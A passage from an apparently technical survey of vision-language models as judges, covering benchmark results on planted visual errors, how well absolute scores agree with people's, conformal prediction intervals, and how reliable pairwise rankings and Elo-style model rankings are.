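Asking a judge several times and taking the majority vote did not reliably help. GPT-4o's macro accuracy rose from 60.3% with one vote to 62.7% with seven. But the open models Qwen2-VL-72B and Molmo-72B lost 1.7 and 2.6 points when Li and colleagues went from one vote to five. A majority vote corrects occasional slips, but it lowers accuracy on pairs that a judge gets wrong more often than right. The two open models seem to have made many such consistent mistakes.

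Yasunaga and colleagues found a different pattern on Multimodal RewardBench, where most judges struggled with reasoning and safety. The best two, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 72% overall. So whether judges seem weaker at seeing or at reasoning depends a good deal on how the test's designers chose the pairs.

Charts should suit reference-free judging, because the information needed to check a claim is usually printed in the image. In *Judging the Judges*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open VLMs with 2 to 9 billion parameters as judges of chart captions and answers to open-ended questions about charts. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku wrote the responses. In one example of reference-free judging working as intended, LLaVA-Critic-7B confirmed a caption's claim that the number of US casinos rose from just over 400 in 2000 to over 500 in 2018. It also flagged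 the caption's remarks about what drove the growth as unsupported by the chart.

For their main comparison, Laskar and colleagues measured how often each judge chose the same response as GPT-4o and as the larger LLaVA-Critic. The figures are percentages of agreement, averaged over several criteria and over runs with and without a reference:

| Judge | Questions, GPT-4o | Questions, larger LLaVA-Critic | Captions on trends, GPT-4o | Captions on trends, larger LLaVA-Critic |
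|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 75.1 | 83.8 | 69.0 | 85.1 |
| XGen-MM-3.8B | 67.6 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 67.3 | 66.4 | 69.6 | 70.3 |
| Idefics-9B | 20.4 | 20.1 | 24.1 | 24.4 |
| ChartGemma-3B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

ChartGemma, a model specialised in charts, scored zeros because it did not follow the instructions or produce the required output format, and Laskar and colleagues counted every verdict their program couldn't read as wrong. The zeros therefore don't measure how well it reads charts, since a model may do that well and still be useless as a judge.

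The high scores are also less informative than they look. LLaVA-Critic-7B learned from GPT-4o's verdicts and shares training data with the larger LLaVA-Critic, so its agreement with either is partly a result of its training. On captions about trends, its agreement with the two differs by 16 points, so GPT-4o and the larger LLaVA-Critic must have disagreed on at least 16% of the pairs. At least one of them was therefore unreliable at picking the caption that fitted the chart better. The results show that a small open judge can often replace a large one on charts, but they don't measure how often either reads the chart correctly.

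### Seeing an error and not penalising it

A judge that prefers the six-car description may have miscounted the cars. It may also be able to count them correctly and prefer the description anyway. Park and colleagues tried to separate these cases. They took correct responses to items from the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark and made copies in which a visual detail was wrong but the reasoning still sounded plausible. They counted an error whenever the judge failed to prefer the correct response:

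$$s(x, r_{\text{flawed}}) \ge s(x, r_{\text{correct}})$$

Here $s$ is the judge's score and $x$ is the image with its question. Equal scores count as an error. Park and colleagues also asked the judge directly about the image. They attributed a bad verdict to poor perception if the judge answered wrongly, and to reliance on the response's text instead of the image if it answered correctly. They call the overall failure to penalise false visual claims "perceptual judgment bias".

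| Judge | Right verdict | Wrong verdict, wrong direct answer | Wrong verdict, right direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| FLEX-Judge-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Perception-Judge-7B | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

Park and colleagues trained Perception-Judge to reduce the bias. All three judges answered the direct question correctly in more than half of the cases where their verdict was wrong, so better visual perception alone would not have prevented those errors.

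It is less clear that the judges detected the error and ignored it. A judge might count the cars correctly when asked "how many cars does the train have?" but never count them while grading a paragraph, because only the question directs its attention to them. It could also have guessed the answer to the direct question. Either way, a model's accuracy at answering questions about images overstates its ability to catch false claims about them.

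When Park and colleagues damaged both the visual details and the reasoning, the untrained judges recognised the correct response more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy fell by over 10 points when only the visual details were wrong. A judge can identify a badly reasoned response as wrong without looking at the image.

The researchers trained Perception-Judge on about 3,000 sets of three responses: a correct one, one with a visual error, and one with errors in both vision and reasoning. For an image of a four-car train, the first might describe it correctly, the second might give it six cars, and the third might also draw an absurd conclusion from the six cars. The model had to rank the three in that order. It was trained with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for the right order, 2/3 or 1/3 for partly right orders, and 0 for the reverse. Because the researchers knew which errors they had planted,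 they didn't need people to label preferences.

Training FLEX-Judge this way cut wrong verdicts on the planted visual errors from 23.5% to 14.3%. General agreement with people improved much less, with accuracy on the benchmark's ordinary pairs without ties rising from 62.3% to 64.5%.

A separate comparison, with 10,000 training examples per version, suggests that the planted errors contributed little even to that. Accuracy rose to 64.1% with training on ordinary preference pairs, 64.4% with training on pairs with planted errors, and 64.8% when training rewarded the full ranking of three. Judges can apparently learn to catch the kind of error they practise on without becoming much better at judging in general.

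### Planted errors in good answers

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test with much stronger judges. The researchers selected 600 images with prompts from seven benchmarks, had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer them, and reviewed the answers by hand. Gemini also wrote a flawed copy of each answer, following instructions for a particular kind of error. Annotators, including some of the researchers, checked every copy. They kept 1,253 with a subtle error that should lower the grade, and 473 with an edit, such as a paraphrase, that should not.

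The errors fall into four groups:

- Visual grounding (500 cases): wrong objects, attributes or positions, invented details and missing ones. One flawed answer turns the strawberries on a table into raspberries.
- Visual reasoning (388 cases): wrong numbers, causes, sequences or readings of charts and signs.
- Long-form writing (187 cases): a story or poem that conflicts with the image or strays from the requested theme.
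- Semantic interpretation (178 cases): wrong cultural references, contradictions and lost nuance.

Not all of these are clear mistakes. In 67 cases, the flawed answer is only less specific, as when "a Tesla" becomes "a vehicle", so leaving the grade unchanged is arguably not an error.

Khan and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B as judges. Only the Qwen model is open, and it is far larger than the 7B judges discussed so far. Each judge was tested with three methods. In single scoring, the judge missed an error if it gave the flawed answer the same score as the original. In pairwise comparison, it missed an error if it didn't choose the original as the better answer. In reference-guided scoring, it saw the original as a reference and missed an error if it gave the flawed answer a perfect score.

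The prompts also varied. The plain version asked for a verdict, and others added a general rubric, a list of criteria such as completeness and visual grounding, or both. When the prompt listed criteria, single scoring missed an error only if none of the relevant criterion scores changed.

In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of real errors that the judge missed. The second is the percentage of harmless edits that did not affect its score or verdict. A good judge has a low first number and a high second one.

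| Judge | Single, plain | Single, criteria and rubric | Reference-guided | Pairwise, plain | Pairwise, criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.3 / 43.4 | 27.9 / 36.5 | 15.1 / 17.3 | 13.1 / 14.6 | 11.6 / 12.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1 / 47.8 | 26.4 / 25.8 | 18.7 / 24.0 | 15.7 / 18.3 | 15.7 / 22.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6 / 43.1 | 24.6 / 27.2 | 19.9 / 22.7 | 22.8 / 12.8 | 14.5 / 12.3 |
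| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.6 / 50.0 | 37.6 / 46.1 | 21.8 / 26.1 | 14.3 / 14.0 | 13.7 / 13.7 |

Judges had the fewest misses in pairwise comparison with criteria, more in reference-guided scoring and the most in single scoring. Using a general rubric without criteria in single scoring slightly raised the miss rates of all four judges, to as high as 47.6% for Claude. The paper's headline figure of more than 50% comes from a parallel test on generated images, which was harder for the judges.

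Errors of visual grounding and semantic interpretation were the hardest to detect under single scoring. Judges missed considerably fewer of both in pairwise comparison. This makes sense in the train example, where a judge that reads only "six cars" may have no reason to count them, but one that also reads "four" can see that the answers disagree on the number.

Some of this success is doubtful because GPT-5.4 also changed its scores after harmless edits. With the plain prompt, it changed its score for 56% of answers with real errors and 52% of those with harmless edits. With criteria and a rubric, it changed its score slightly more often for harmless edits than for errors. Single scoring also counts any change as a detection, even an increase. Many of the apparent detections may therefore be ordinary score variation, and asking for several scores creates more chances for one of them to change.

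In pairwise comparison, the judges rarely treated a harmless edit as making no difference, so they are poor at recognising ties. Their low miss rates on real errors are still impressive, since guessing would miss at least half. But the three methods define a miss too differently for exact comparison.

Gemini's lead in pairwise comparison also calls for some caution, because Gemini wrote both the original answers and the errors. The ranking of methods may not hold for small open judges. When Li and colleagues tested LLaVA-Critic on VL-RewardBench, its pointwise version scored 52.9% and its pairwise version 47.4%. Pointwise scoring was 9.1 points better on hallucinations, the errors for which Khan and colleagues found comparison most useful.

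More reasoning helped Khan and colleagues' judges score single answers but generally made their pairwise verdicts worse. The researchers also had another model read the Gemini judge's written justifications. Some of these, mostly in single scoring, mentioned a mistake that the score didn't reflect. This is more direct evidence than Park and colleagues' that a judge can identify an error without penalising it. Counting these cases as detections improved the results only marginally, so in most of the remaining misses the justification didn't mention the mistake.

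### When a reference helps

References seem to help in these results. All four of Khan and colleagues' judges missed fewer errors with a reference than when they scored an answer alone. If the reference answer is that the train has four cars, even a judge that can't count them can reject "six".

That test was unusually easy, though, because the flawed answer matched the reference word for word except for the error. When Khan and colleagues replaced the references with newly generated paraphrases, Gemini's miss rate rose from 15.1% to 18.8% and Qwen's from 21.8% to 23.1%. An independently written answer would usually differ from the reference much more. The references were also nearly all correct, so the experiment doesn't show how much a wrong reference would mislead a judge.

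A correct reference can still be too narrow. Gemini gave less than a perfect score to 85% of the answers with real errors, but also to 83% of those with harmless edits. It seems to have penalised almost any difference from the reference. This is a serious fault for open-ended questions. A reference description of the park might mention the potted plants but not the fence, and a response that mentions the fence but not the plants could be just as good.

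References are therefore most useful for questions with one right answer, such as a count, a value on a chart or the solution to a math problem. A program can often compare the answer with the reference, without a judge. But a correct answer can follow from flawed steps, and finding those steps requires a person or a model to read the reasoning.

The argument for reference-free judging is stronger for descriptions, advice and creative writing. A reference poem about a lighthouse, for example, is little help in grading another one. Pairwise comparison with stated criteria is reasonable for these tasks, at least with a strong judge, provided that the two responses differ on the facts that matter. If both wrongly say that the train has six cars, comparing them won't draw attention to the mistake.

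The hardest responses to grade are open-ended ones whose quality depends on small visual details. A single reference is too narrow, and a judge without one often misses the details. Khan and colleagues recommend adding human review or a test designed for the task. For the train, a short list of verified facts (four red cars, standing still, a fence behind) might work better than a model description because it would leave the writer free to choose the wording.

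## How far absolute scores can be trusted

LLaVA-Critic learned to score responses by copying GPT-4o. This raises the questions of whether its scores match GPT-4o's, whether they match people's, and how much a user can learn about a response from a single score, such as 4 out of 5. There is some reason to doubt such scores, since even strong judges missed more planted errors when scoring answers one at a time than with any other method tested.

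### Agreement with the teacher and with people

LLaVA-Critic-7B's scores had an average correlation of 0.732 with GPT-4o's on seven benchmarks, but only 0.314 with human scores on MLLM-as-a-Judge. For the 72B version, the correlations were 0.754 and 0.393. The comparison with GPT-4o covered 14,174 responses that Xiong and colleagues had collected from 13 models. The 7B judge's correlation with GPT-4o ranged from 0.510 to 0.940 between benchmarks.

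Factors other than the change of labels could also explain the drop. The seven benchmarks used grading instructions that LLaVA-Critic had seen in training. They also covered models ranging from GPT-4o to much weaker ones such as InstructBLIP, and a high correlation is easier to reach when quality varies widely.

Both tests include the MM-Vet questions. On these, LLaVA-Critic-7B's scores had a correlation of 0.733 with GPT-4o's scores and 0.272 with people's. Different questions can't explain this gap, though the responses and grading instructions did differ between the tests. GPT-4o's own correlation with people on MM-Vet was only 0.342.

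Agreement with a teacher puts surprisingly loose limits on agreement with people. If a judge's correlation with its teacher is $r_{JT}$ and the teacher's correlation with people is $r_{TH}$, the judge's correlation with people on the same responses can lie anywhere in the range

$$r_{JT}\,r_{TH} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{JT}^2)(1-r_{TH}^2)}$$

The judge's scores have a correlation of 0.732 with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's have a correlation of 0.439 with people's on MLLM-as-a-Judge. Given these two figures, the correlation between the judge and people could be anywhere from −0.29 to 0.93. If the judge's departures from GPT-4o were unrelated to people's opinions, we'd expect the middle of that range, 0.32. The measured 0.314 is very close, although this may be luck because the 0.732 comes from other benchmarks. The same calculation gives 0.33 for the 72B judge, so its measured 0.393 is somewhat better than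 we'd expect if it only imitated GPT-4o.

Ranking two judges by their agreement with the teacher, GPT-4o, can even put them in the wrong order. A version of LLaVA-Critic built on the 8B model LLaVA-NeXT agreed with GPT-4o better than the untrained LLaVA-OneVision-72B did (0.713 against 0.634), but the untrained model agreed slightly better with people (0.287 against 0.272).

Testing a judge against its teacher is still a reasonable check that the training worked. When Xiong and colleagues ranked the 13 models by their average scores, LLaVA-Critic-7B's rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.911 with GPT-4o's, compared with 0.603 for its base model. Averaging over many responses cancels much of the random error in single scores, but it doesn't remove a preference that the judge shares with GPT-4o.

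### How much a score of 4 tells a user

*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compares three judges' scores with human scores for 5,717 responses in MLLM-as-a-Judge. The judges are LLaVA-Critic-7B; Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, an open general-purpose model; and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed one. The last row of the table shows a rule that gives every response a 4, with figures calculated from the paper's counts of human scores.

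| Judge | Same score as the person | Within one point | Average error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 32.2% | 75.1% | 1.031 | 0.402 |
| Phi-4 | 34.2% | 76.1% | 1.005 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.1% | 70.3% | 1.122 | 0.459 |
| Always 4 | 31.3% | 76.4% | 1.035 | none |

The judges are hardly better than the rule on the first three measures. Only the correlation shows that they have some ability to tell better responses from worse ones, which the rule lacks.

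Kumar and colleagues report a correlation of 0.402 for LLaVA-Critic-7B, higher than the 0.314 from Xiong and colleagues, because they calculated it on all 14 datasets pooled together. The average of the 14 datasets' correlations is 0.317, nearly the same as the earlier figure.

The errors follow a pattern. This table shows how far the judge's score was above or below the person's, on average:

| Judge | Person gave 1 | Person gave 2 | Person gave 3 | Person gave 4 | Person gave 5 |
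|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | +1.73 | +1.21 | +0.79 | +0.10 | −0.74 |
| Phi-4 | +1.98 | +1.13 | +0.34 | −0.35 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.89 | +0.43 | +0.23 | −0.15 | −0.87 |

On average, all three judges score poor responses too high and excellent ones too low. Some of this is unavoidable, because a judge can only err upwards on a response that deserves a 1. But the errors on poor responses are large. LLaVA-Critic-7B gave a 4 or 5 to 37% of the responses that people had scored 1, and Phi-4 did so for 47%.

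Gemini did this for only 17%, but it tends to give scores at the two ends of the scale, which its averages don't show. Of the responses that people scored 3, it scored 18% as 1, 30% as 5 and only 12% as 3.

Chen and colleagues found that earlier judge models tended to give high scores. The first Gemini model mostly gave scores around 4, and about 80% of the scores from two Qwen-VL models were 4 or 5. The researchers suspect that the models' training data contained too few negative judgements.

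From the published error rates for LLaVA-Critic-7B, we can work out how likely each human score is, given the judge's score. When the judge gives a 4, the human score is 4 in about 33% of cases, 3 in 25%, 5 in 24%, and 1 or 2 in 18%. Among all responses, these shares are 31%, 22%, 23% and 24%, so a user learns very little from a 4. A 1 is more informative, because people gave a 1 or 2 to about 69% of the responses that the judge scored 1.

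Scores also change for reasons unrelated to quality. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4V and Gemini score the same responses six times. More than half of the runs gave the same score for 61% of responses with GPT-4V but only 5% with Gemini. In another test, they made answers longer without changing their meaning, and the average score rose by 0.6 points with GPT-4V and 0.75 with Gemini.

The probability that a model assigns to its chosen score doesn't reliably indicate when the score is wrong either. Gemini 2.5 Flash put more than 99% on a single score for 83% of the responses, yet it matched the human score for only 32%. LLaVA-Critic-7B put more than 99% on a single score for 26% of the responses. This rose to 51% when Kumar and colleagues removed the instruction to analyse the image and response first, although exact agreement with human scores hardly changed.

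### From a score to an interval

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a range of plausible values instead of a single one. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, applied it to judges of text, and Kumar and colleagues used it for VLMs. It requires no retraining of the judge. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

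1. Collect $n$ responses that people have scored, called the calibration set, and have the judge score them too.
2. Calculate the error for each response, $|\hat{y} - y|$, where $\hat{y}$ is the judge's score and $y$ the person's.
3. Choose $\alpha$, the share of misses to accept, such as 0.10. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the error quantile, $\hat{q}$.
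4. For a new response, report the interval from $\hat{y} - \hat{q}$ to $\hat{y} + \hat{q}$.

With 99 calibration responses and $\alpha = 0.10$, the position is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 1.5 points and the judge gives a new response a 3, the interval runs from 1.5 to 4.5. When the new response's error is sorted with the 99 calibration errors, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error.

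This reasoning requires exchangeability, which means that the calibration responses and the new one could swap places without changing any probabilities. Kumar and colleagues met this condition by randomly splitting the benchmark into calibration and test halves. Calibrating a judge on photo captions and then using it on charts would break the condition, and the 90% would no longer hold. Responses from a new model could also break the condition.

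The main method, R2CCP, uses the probabilities that the judge gave to each of the five scores to train a small neural network, which estimates how likely each human score is. The interval covers the part of the scale where this estimated likelihood is above a cut-off, which is again set on the calibration half. For LLaVA-Critic-7B, 90% of the human scores fell inside their intervals, which were 3.05 points wide on average. The simple method's intervals averaged 3.23 points.

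An interval 3.05 points wide covers about three quarters of the scale, which spans four points from 1 to 5. If the interval is centred on 3, it runs from 1.475 to 4.525 and contains the scores 2, 3 and 4. If it ends at 5, it starts at 1.95 and excludes only a score of 1. The judges' instructions define 2 as "fair" and 5 as "excellent", so an interval containing both would be little help to someone deciding whether to use the response.

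Without a judge, a range from 2 to 5 for every response would have contained 88.8% of the human scores, so LLaVA-Critic-7B's scores narrowed the range very little. When Kumar and colleagues widened the intervals to end on whole scores, the average width rose to 3.60 and coverage to 98.1%, but 69% of the intervals ran from 1 to 5.

The 90% is also an average over all responses. For responses that people had scored 1, the original intervals contained the human score only 53% of the time. A user can't find the worst mistakes by looking for wide intervals either, because the average width was 2.98 where LLaVA-Critic-7B matched the human score and 2.89 where it was off by four points.

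### Ranking and scoring on different tasks

Kumar and colleagues also calibrated LLaVA-Critic-7B separately on each of the 14 datasets. The average width ranged from 2.08 points on questions about image aesthetics to 3.50 on infographics. Ordering the datasets by width gave similar results for the other two judges, with rank correlations of 0.93 for Phi-4 and 0.82 for Gemini.

Some of the tasks with wide intervals had relatively high correlations. To measure this, the researchers define a ranking-scoring gap:

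$$\text{gap} = |\rho| - \left(1 - \frac{w}{4}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation with human scores and $w$ is the average interval width. The term in brackets is 1 when the interval has no width and 0 when it covers the whole scale. For all tasks combined, LLaVA-Critic-7B's gap is 0.402 − (1 − 3.05/4) = 0.16. A positive gap is supposed to mean that a judge orders responses better than it scores them.

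| Dataset | Interval width | Correlation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AesBench (aesthetics) | 2.08 | 0.402 | −0.08 |
| WIT (multilingual text) | 2.38 | 0.164 | −0.24 |
| COCO (everyday photos) | 2.43 | 0.362 | −0.03 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 3.08 | 0.507 | +0.28 |
| MathVista (mathematics) | 3.37 | 0.376 | +0.22 |
| DiffusionDB (generated images) | 3.41 | 0.089 | −0.06 |
| InfographicVQA (infographics) | 3.50 | 0.411 | +0.29 |

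The difference between ranking and scoring is clearest on charts, where LLaVA-Critic-7B had its highest correlation but its intervals were still 3.08 points wide on average. The researchers explain that a judge can put responses in the right order without giving each one the right score, and they recommend pairwise comparison where intervals are wide.

Much of this has a simpler explanation. If we predict human scores from a judge's scores with the best-fitting straight line, the typical error is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times the spread of the human scores. With a correlation of 0.507, that factor is 0.86, so even the best judge score on charts reduces the error by only 14%. Halving the error would take a correlation of about 0.87. At the correlations in the table, the width depends mainly on how much the human scores vary.

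This also means a narrow interval doesn't prove that a judge is good. LLaVA-Critic-7B has a narrower interval on WIT than on charts, although its correlation on WIT is only 0.164. If people give most responses to a task similar scores, even a judge that guesses will have narrow intervals. Kumar and colleagues recommend treating narrow intervals as a sign that scores are reliable, but this is justified only if the correlation is also high.

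The gap is hard to interpret because a perfect judge and a useless one both have a gap of 0. The perfect judge has a correlation of 1 and intervals of zero width, while the useless one has a correlation of 0 and intervals that cover the whole scale. The overall gap of 0.16 also depends on pooling the tasks, and it shrinks to 0.03 if we average the 14 correlations and the 14 widths first. The evidence that LLaVA-Critic-7B is bad at scoring is strong, but the evidence that it is good at ranking is limited to some tasks, and a correlation of 0.5 is still modest.

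Calibrating by type of task makes the intervals somewhat more useful. Kumar and colleagues sorted the datasets into easy, medium and hard groups and gave each group its own cut-off. After rounding to whole scores, the average interval width fell from 3.55 to 2.96 on the easy group and rose from 3.63 to 3.78 on the hard group. Combining the three judges' probabilities produced wider intervals than using Gemini's alone (3.14 against 2.85).

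Calibration also requires human scores, the expense that automatic judging is meant to avoid. In these experiments, about 1,700 scored responses gave coverage of 88.7%, which was nearly enough.

### Whether noisy labels explain the wide intervals

The judges may be better than these results suggest. According to Kumar and colleagues, only one person scored each response in MLLM-as-a-Judge. If that person is unusually strict or makes a mistake, the interval has to cover the error even when the judge model is right. Reasonable people can also disagree about whether a description deserves a 3 or a 4.

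Chen and colleagues showed people the judge models' scores and asked whether they agreed. People agreed with 70% of GPT-4V's scores and 68% of the first Gemini model's, although Gemini's scores had a correlation of only 0.304 with human scores. This test is lenient, because a reader who sees a score first may accept it as reasonable even if they would not have chosen it themselves.

Kumar and colleagues repeated their experiment on Polaris, a set of 8,726 image captions with scores averaged over several annotators. With the same judge and method, the average width fell from 3.05 to 0.68. LLaVA-Critic-7B's scores had a correlation of 0.906 with the human scores and matched them for 80.9% of the captions.

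However, the task changed along with the labels. Polaris contains only captions, and many of them are easy to grade. The published error rates imply that humans gave at least 47% of the captions the lowest score, 1, and LLaVA-Critic-7B gave the same score to 99.6% of those. It did fairly well on captions that humans scored 4, matching 64% of the scores, but it matched only 13% of the 2s, 32% of the 3s and 28% of the 5s.

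Averaged labels don't guarantee narrow intervals either. On a sample of 924 Polaris captions, Phi-4's correlation was 0.128 and its average interval width was 3.60. Sheng and colleagues applied the same R2CCP method to GPT-4o mini's scores for text summaries, using labels averaged over three people. The intervals were 0.69 points wide for consistency with the original text but 2.62 for coherence.

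Noisy labels probably do widen the intervals on MLLM-as-a-Judge, but the factor of 4.5 doesn't measure by how much. Measuring the effect would require several people to score the same MLLM-as-a-Judge responses again. For now, the 3.05 points describe how well LLaVA-Critic-7B predicts one annotator's score, and a single score is less certain than the average of several annotators' scores.

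## How reliable pairwise rankings are

A judge model may reliably pick the better of two responses even if it wavers between a 3 and a 4 when scoring one of them alone. Consistent scoring requires applying the same standard to every response, while comparison only requires detecting a difference between two. If a judge tends to overrate chart captions, it overrates both captions of a chart, so the bias doesn't affect which one wins.

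Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GenArena*, tested this on generated images and videos, which a judge can also grade separately or compare directly. They had the same models judge the same pairs both ways and counted how often the outcome matched people's preferences. These are the percentages for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM with no special training as a judge:

| Task and test set | Separate grades | Direct comparison |
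|---|---|---|
| Image generation, GenAI-Bench | 49.1 | 60.5 |
| Image editing, GenAI-Bench | 73.4 | 83.9 |
| Image editing, EditScore-Bench | 58.3 | 83.7 |
| Video generation, GenAI-Bench | 62.0 | 73.3 |
| Video generation, VideoGen-RewardBench | 57.0 | 61.5 |

Some of the difference may come from tied grades. A result of 49.1% is slightly below chance, which could happen if the researchers counted ties as failures to pick the winner. Comparison didn't help every judge. UnifiedReward, a model trained to evaluate, fell from 75.0% to 73.3% on EditScore-Bench when it compared outputs directly. For text about images, LLaVA-Critic's pointwise version did better than its pairwise version on VL-RewardBench.

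Direct comparisons were also more stable than preferences derived from grades. Li, Qu and colleagues ran the 8B judge five times on the same inputs and measured agreement between the runs with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha was 0.86 for direct comparisons and 0.73 for preferences derived from grades on GenAI-Bench, and 0.71 and 0.58 on EditScore-Bench. Alpha doesn't measure accuracy, since a judge can make the same mistake in every run.

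### What a comparison leaves out

A pairwise verdict shows which response the judge prefers, not whether that response is good. A model's win rate also depends on its opponents, so it rises when weak models join the comparison, even if its responses stay the same.

The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of models. GenArena has 6,086 prompts and ranks 14 image models. Grading every model's output for every prompt would take about 85,000 verdicts, while comparing every pair of models on every prompt in both orders would take about 1.1 million. Developers can avoid most of these comparisons by judging a sample of the pairs and estimating Elo ratings from the results, but the ratings are then less certain.

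Comparisons can also contradict each other. A judge may prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. This can happen for a reason, for example if A is more accurate than B, B is more detailed than C, and C is clearer than A. It can also happen by chance. If three responses have a true order and a judge gets each pair right 70% of the time, with independent errors, it will produce such a cycle 21% of the time.

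Human preferences also contain cycles, especially when they come from several people. *You Only Judge Once* collected about 94,000 pairwise judgements from people for a benchmark of answers about videos and combined them into 57,998 preferences. It then deleted 22% of these preferences to remove all cycles. Elo ratings hide cycles by giving each model a single number that fits the verdicts as well as possible.

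### How often judges pick the right response

In 2024, Xiong and colleagues tested LLaVA-Critic on 2,000 pairs from WildVision Arena, an online platform where people compare two models' responses about images. The comparison prompts came from the set used in training, but people supplied the labels. The table also includes GPT-4o and the models LLaVA-Critic was built on, before their critic training.

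| Judge | Accuracy with ties | Accuracy without ties | Kendall's tau for the ranking of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, untrained | 53.1% | 64.0% | 0.715 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 59.6% | 72.2% | 0.763 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B, untrained | 59.4% | 70.8% | 0.763 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 60.5% | 73.6% | 0.779 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 73.4% | 0.819 |

A tau of 0.763 means that LLaVA-Critic-7B ordered about 88% of model pairs the same way people did. Training improved the small judge considerably but raised the large one's accuracy without ties by less than three points. By this measure, open judges had already caught up with GPT-4o in 2024.

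The gap reappeared in later tests. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026), which introduces a judge of the same name, lists results on Multimodal RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 50%. Of the benchmark's tasks, reasoning is the closest to judging text about images.

| Judge | Reasoning | Average of all four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.9% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B (open) | 57.3% | 58.5% |
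| Qwen3-VL-32B (open) | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.6% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5 | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| MJ1 | 76.4% | 77.0% |

In early 2026, leading closed models scored between about 70% and 76% on average, and the best general-purpose open model scored about 64%. The gap between the best closed and open models was much wider on reasoning, at 22 points. Several of these models already have successors.

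MJ1 nearly closes that gap with only further training of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. It averages 0.7 points more than Gemini 3 Pro, a difference too small to mean much on 4,000 pairs, and is three points behind on reasoning. MJ1 shows how much training can improve an open model, but its own weights may not be open, since the paper offers a demo and doesn't mention releasing them.

No judge leads on all three test sets in *You Only Judge Once*. Two are older sets of response pairs. The third is the paper's own set of 240 prompts, where the judge has to pick the best of four responses and guessing would be right 25% of the time. Some of the figures for LLaVA-Critic and for R1-Reward, an open judge that reasons before its verdict, come from earlier papers. The "one-pass judge" is the paper's own 4-billion-parameter model.

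| Judge | VL-RewardBench, macro accuracy | Multimodal RewardBench | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.0% | 64.6% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 82.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 67.1% | 79.0% | 60.8% |
| R1-Reward-7B | 71.4% | 82.2% | 58.8% |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 44.0% | 62.2% | 56.3% |
| One-pass judge | 82.2% | 73.2% | 62.5% |

GPT-5 is far ahead on the last test but near the bottom on Multimodal RewardBench. It generated some of the responses in the last test, so self-preference may have raised its score there. The one-pass judge leads on VL-RewardBench by seven points but trails GPT-5 by almost 25 in finding the best of four. A high position on one leaderboard is weak evidence about another, so developers choosing a judge should test it on material similar to their own.

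### From single verdicts to a ranking of models

A judge that gets three pairs in ten wrong may still rank two models correctly, depending on how its errors are distributed.

Suppose model A truly gives the better response to 60% of prompts and model B to the other 40%. The judge is right 70% of the time, and its errors are random. It awards A a win when A is better and the judge is right, or when B is better and the judge is wrong:

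$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.54$$

So A's measured win rate is 54%. More generally, if $w$ is the true win rate and $a$ is the judge's accuracy, the measured rate is

$$w' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (2a - 1)\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If the judge is right 70% of the time ($a = 0.7$) and its errors are random, A's measured win rate falls from 60% to 54%, so its lead over an even split shrinks to 40% of its true size. A's Elo lead falls from about 70 points to 28. The order stays right as long as the judge is better than chance.

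But the smaller lead is harder to distinguish from luck. Over 500 comparisons, the standard error of the measured win rate is $\sqrt{0.54 \times 0.46 / 500}$, or 2.2 points. A's win rate is therefore 1.8 standard errors above a tie, just short of the usual threshold of two. With the same 500 prompts, a judge that was always right would put A 4.6 standard errors ahead. The 70% judge would need more than 3,000 prompts to reach 4.6.

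Even so, across 500 comparisons this judge would put A ahead of B about 96% of the time. GenArena shows the same effect in practice. Its leaderboard judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, agreed with people on only 68% of single pairs. Yet the judge's ranking of 11 models on basic image editing had a rank correlation of 0.87 with that of LMArena, a public site where people vote between models' outputs.

Systematic error behaves differently. Suppose the judge likes B's style, perhaps because B's responses contain more detail. When A's response is better, the judge notices only 60% of the time, but when B's is better, it notices 85% of the time. Its overall accuracy is still 70%, since $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.85 = 0.70$. But A's measured win rate is now

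$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.42$$

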